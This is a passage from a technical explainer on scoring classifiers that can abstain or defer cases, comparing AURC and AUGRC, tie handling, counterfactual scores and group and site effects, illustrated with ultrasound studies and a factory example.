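Traub and colleagues' replacement, AUGRC, is the area under the generalized risk curve. The denominator of generalized risk is always the full set of cases. Model C's generalized risk is 10 percent in the first nine rows and 20 percent in the last. Model D's is zero for three rows, rises to 30 percent over the next three and stays there. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives areas of 0.100 for Model C and 0.165 for Model D, so the better model now has the better score.

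If every mistake counts equally, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and the failure AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})+\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

For Model C this is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.100. Improving either accuracy or the ranking, with the other held fixed, always lowers the score. AUGRC also has a simple meaning: it is half the probability that, of two randomly chosen cases, the one with the more confident prediction is wrong. (Traub and colleagues leave out the "half".)

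The formula gives a model with 88.4 percent accuracy an AUGRC of about 0.7 percent if it is less confident in every mistake than in any correct prediction, and 5.8 percent if its confidence scores are random. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.0 percent for a model with that accuracy, so the model's confidence scores achieve a little over half of the possible improvement over random ones.

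At any single coverage level, selective and generalized risk rank two models the same way, because both models have decided the same number of cases. AURC and AUGRC disagree only because AUGRC gives less weight to low coverage levels, where one mistake can mean a selective risk of 100 percent. That weighting suits a factory that wants to automate most of its readings, but a factory that planned to automate only the three most confident readings in ten would be better off with Model D, which makes no mistakes on those readings. For such cases, Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area under only the relevant part of the curve.

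They compared the two measures on 13 ways of computing confidence and six image datasets. Switching measures changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, one method rose from eighth to third. Resampling the test images 500 times showed that the rankings under each measure were fairly stable, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. However, on the original test sets, the same method, or the same tied methods, ranked first under both measures on all six datasets.

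### Ties and endpoints

AURC can also depend on how it is coded. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found two faults in published code for AURC, both of which matter when many predictions have the same confidence. Their paper, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommended AURC as the main score for methods that detect a classifier's mistakes. Two years later, several of these researchers helped design its replacement, AUGRC.

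Suppose Model C gives the same score of 1.0 to its first five predictions, one of which is wrong. No cut-off can separate them, but one of the published programs treated tied predictions as separate decisions. With such code, Model C's AURC is 0.303 if the wrong prediction is first in the file and 0.095 if it is fifth.

The other program did not define a proper endpoint for the curve. Model C's lowest coverage above zero is now 50 percent. If the code counts the risk below that level as zero, AURC drops to 0.075, and the model scores better because it fails to rank its top predictions. Jaeger and colleagues instead extend the last measured risk, here 20 percent, down to zero coverage, which gives an AURC of 0.175.

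AUGRC avoids the endpoint problem because a system that decides nothing has a generalized risk of exactly zero. In this example, however, AUGRC can still vary between 0.060 and 0.100 depending on the order of tied predictions in the file. Giving tied predictions their average rank, as Nazarov and colleagues do, produces a score of 0.080. An evaluator should publish the code for either measure along with the scores.

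### What an area leaves out

An area depends only on the order of the predictions, so two systems with the same order have the same AUGRC, even if one has a sensible built-in threshold and the other defers every case. For the factory's Model B, the area would not show whether 90 was a good number of readings to defer. A system that returns only actions, with no confidence score, has a single point instead of a curve.

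An area also gives weight to cut-offs that nobody will use. Suppose every mistake carries a loss of 1 and every review a loss of *r*. A system that decides a share *c* of its cases, with generalized risk *G*(*c*), then has an average loss of *G*(*c*) + *r*(1 − *c*) per case. Averaged over all values of *c*, this is AUGRC + *r*/2. Ranking models by AUGRC is therefore the same as ranking them by average loss for a deployer who picks the coverage uniformly at random and treats all mistakes as equally bad. A hospital or factory would choose its coverage deliberately and treat some mistakes as worse than others.

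A thyroid study shows how little an area reveals about the chosen operating point. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five neural networks to judge whether a lump in the thyroid gland was malignant. Their system sends an image to a radiologist if its uncertainty is too high. It suggests no needle biopsy if the average probability of cancer is low, recommends a biopsy if it is high, and sends anything in between to the radiologist as well. They tried three measures of uncertainty, each with its own cut-offs, on 5,000 images:

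| Uncertainty measure | AURC | AUGRC | Sent to a radiologist | Malignant images with "no biopsy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the networks (mutual information) | 0.045 | 0.030 | 31.1% | 0.39% |
| Variance of the networks' probabilities | 0.036 | 0.026 | 30.0% | 0.22% |
| Low probability for the leading class | 0.031 | 0.023 | 32.3% | 0.14% |

The last measure does best on both areas and misses the fewest cancers. But it doesn't save the radiologists any work, and the differences in the share of images they receive are well within the margin of error.

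### Choosing a curve, a fixed coverage or a price

When the deployer can assign a value, or a range of values, to each outcome, expected utility is the best choice because it scores the system as the deployer will use it. It is also the only one of the three that naturally accounts for a missed hazard being 20 times as bad as a false alert.

When the number of reviewers is fixed but the relative weights of mistakes and reviews are unknown, it makes sense to compare models at the coverage those reviewers allow. If they can check one case in ten, that means counting each model's mistakes at 90 percent coverage. Nazarov and colleagues' model classified breast ultrasound scans from 811 patients and was wrong on 94. When it deferred its 80 least confident cases, 67 mistakes remained, while deferring 80 at random would have left about 85. Deferring another 80 left 43. The first 80 deferred cases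 therefore included 27 mistakes and the next 80 included 24. If reviewers corrected all of them, reviewing the second batch would be worthwhile as long as avoiding one mistake was worth at least 3.3 reviews.

When neither prices nor capacity is known, the evaluator should publish the whole curve. If one model's curve is below another's at every coverage level, it has the lower cost at any review price, provided that all mistakes are equally bad and both models defer to equally good reviewers. If the curves cross, the deployer has to decide how the cost of a review compares with the cost of a mistake. For example, the curves for Models C and D cross at 40 percent coverage. With perfect reviewers, and with each model at the cut-off that minimizes its total cost, Model D costs less if a review costs under a sixth as much as a mistake, and Model C costs less otherwise. The area under the curve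 is most useful to researchers who need one number per method across many datasets, but they should publish the curves too.

### What if the system had not been allowed to abstain?

Drawing a curve requires the predictions the system would have made on the cases where it abstained. Vendors often hide these predictions, so the evaluator has to estimate what Choe and colleagues call the counterfactual score, the average score the system would have received if it had answered every case.

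Choe and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier that faces 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. It answers all the easy cases correctly, then answers a random fifth of the hard ones and gets 8 of those 10 right. Its selective accuracy is 58/60, or 97 percent. Each hard case it answered represents five hard cases, so if it had answered all 100 cases, it would have been right on about 50 + 5 × 8 = 90, a counterfactual score of 90 percent. A second classifier that gets only 6 of the 10 right has a selective accuracy of 93 percent and a counterfactual score of 80 percent. The two classifiers differ by about 3 points in selective accuracy but by 10 in counterfactual score.

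In practice, cases don't divide neatly into easy and hard, so the method estimates two functions of the input *x*. One is the probability π(*x*) that the system abstains, and the other is the average score μ(*x*) when it answers. The estimate of the counterfactual score is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mu(x_i)+\frac{1-R_i}{1-\pi(x_i)}\bigl(S_i-\mu(x_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the system abstained on case *i* and 0 if it answered, and *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is its score on that case. The first term predicts the score from similar cases that the system answered. The second corrects the prediction with the actual scores, giving more weight to answers on inputs where the system usually abstains.

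The method requires the system to sometimes answer cases of every kind, which rules out most fixed thresholds. It also needs test cases that are independent of the training data, and flexible models for the two functions. In 1,000 simulated comparisons of two classifiers, the method's 95 percent confidence intervals missed the true difference 5 percent of the time, as they should, when the researchers used random forests for these functions, but every time when they used linear models.

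For safety-critical products, Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require vendors to reveal the hidden prediction in an agreed share of the cases where the product abstains. The product can still abstain for its users, so nobody has to act on the revealed predictions. They cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that found 16 incidents in which the software handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. A score that covers only the system's own decisions could leave out such crashes.

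The counterfactual score matters when the hidden predictions serve as a backup, for example when a driver is distracted. It also matters to a customer who is testing a free version that abstains before paying for one that doesn't. It matters much less to a factory whose engineers always answer the deferred cases. A manager there might even prefer a classifier whose hidden predictions are bad, because that means it defers the right cases. An older measure, which Choe and colleagues discuss for contrast, rewards this by counting both the correct answers and the withheld cases that the system would have got wrong. On that measure, the second classifier scores 72 and the first scores 66.

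### When abstention widens the gap between groups

Abstention can lower the average error rate while making things worse for some of the people or machines that the system serves. Suppose 900 of the factory's readings come from new machines and 100 from old ones, and a model's mistakes on the old machines are all confident ones:

| Machines | Error rate with every reading decided | Readings deferred | Mistakes among those | Selective risk afterwards |
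|---|---|---|---|---|
| New (900) | 45/900 = 5.0% | 80 | 36 | 9/820 = 1.1% |
| Old (100) | 10/100 = 10.0% | 20 | 0 | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| All (1,000) | 55/1,000 = 5.5% | 100 | 36 | 19/900 = 2.1% |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but the old machines' error rate rises, and the gap between the groups more than doubles. Neither the overall curve nor its area would reveal this. Jones and colleagues showed in 2020 that selective classification can affect groups unevenly.

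Nazarov and colleagues have since looked for a similar imbalance between patients with and without cancer. Each of their 811 patients had two ultrasound images and a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. The model averaged its cancer probabilities for the two images, and its confidence rose with the average's distance from 0.5. The researchers set a cut-off that kept 90 percent of a separate group of patients, then applied it unchanged to the test patients. It kept 90.6 percent of the test patients overall, but 94.1 percent of those with benign lumps and only 83.4 percent of those with cancer, a gap of 10.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 6.1 to 15.5). A second type of model had a gap of 7.5 points.

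This gap may well be good, since it sends a larger share of the cancers to a doctor. Cancers made up 58 percent of the deferred cases but only 33 percent of all patients, so the doctors would need to allow for a more serious caseload than the average suggests. More worryingly, the model did not defer 221 of the cancers and called 46 of them benign. Those 46 are 17 percent of all the cancers in the test, and the coverage of 90.6 percent does not reveal them. An evaluator should therefore report both coverage and unsafe decisions for each group and each true class.

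### When the cut-off moves to a new site

A cut-off that gives the right coverage in one hospital can give a very different one in another. Sadib and colleagues tested this by training a final version of their thyroid system on the original collection, fixing its cut-offs and applying it to 614 images from another collection. They used several sets of cut-offs. The fairest comparison uses the same target for both collections, which was to let 80 percent of the images through the uncertainty check:

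| Result | Original collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant images | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60.0% | 36.0% |
| "No biopsy" suggested | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| Malignant share of recommended biopsies | 95.1% | 62.4% |

(The study's abstract gives a review rate of 83.7 percent for the new collection, but that figure comes from a stricter cut-off than the 31.1 percent it reports for the original one.)

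A clinic that had planned for 311 reviews per 1,000 images would have had to do 630. Part of the change comes from the mix of cases, since the system was always more likely to defer benign images. If it had treated benign and malignant images as it did in the original collection, the new mix would still have raised the review rate to about 44 percent and lowered the malignant share of recommended biopsies to about 83 percent. The rest comes from differences in the images themselves, including how the researchers cropped them. The system recommended a biopsy for 22 percent of benign images in the new collection, up from 10 percent in the original.

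Deferring twice as often therefore didn't keep the automatic recommendations reliable. None of the six images with a "no biopsy" suggestion was malignant, but with so few images the true error rate could be as high as 39 percent.

On the breast scans, coverage moved in the opposite direction. Nazarov and colleagues held out one make of scanner at a time, set the cut-off on the others to keep 90 percent of patients, and tested it on the held-out one. Coverage on the three scanners with enough patients ranged from 92.5 to 95.9 percent, so the system deferred 4 to 8 percent of cases instead of the intended 10. All the scanners belonged to one institution, and the change might be larger at a different hospital.

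The same test shows why a better area may not help in practice. On one scanner, a rule that also used how far the two images disagreed had a slightly better AUGRC than confidence alone. But at the cut-off taken from the other scanners, it accepted nine more cases than confidence alone did, and three more of its accepted cases were mistakes.

Cut-offs meant to limit risk can also fail. Jaeger and colleagues chose one to keep selective risk on photographs at or below 15 percent. It worked on ordinary test images, but the risk rose above the limit as they corrupted the images more heavily.

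A new site can check its coverage within days, because counting deferrals doesn't require true labels. Checking the error rate takes longer, since someone has to find out which decisions were right. Nazarov and colleagues recommend leaving the model and cut-off unchanged for the first test at a new site and reporting the coverage overall and for each diagnosis. The evaluator should recalibrate on local data only after that test, so that the results show how much recalibration helped.
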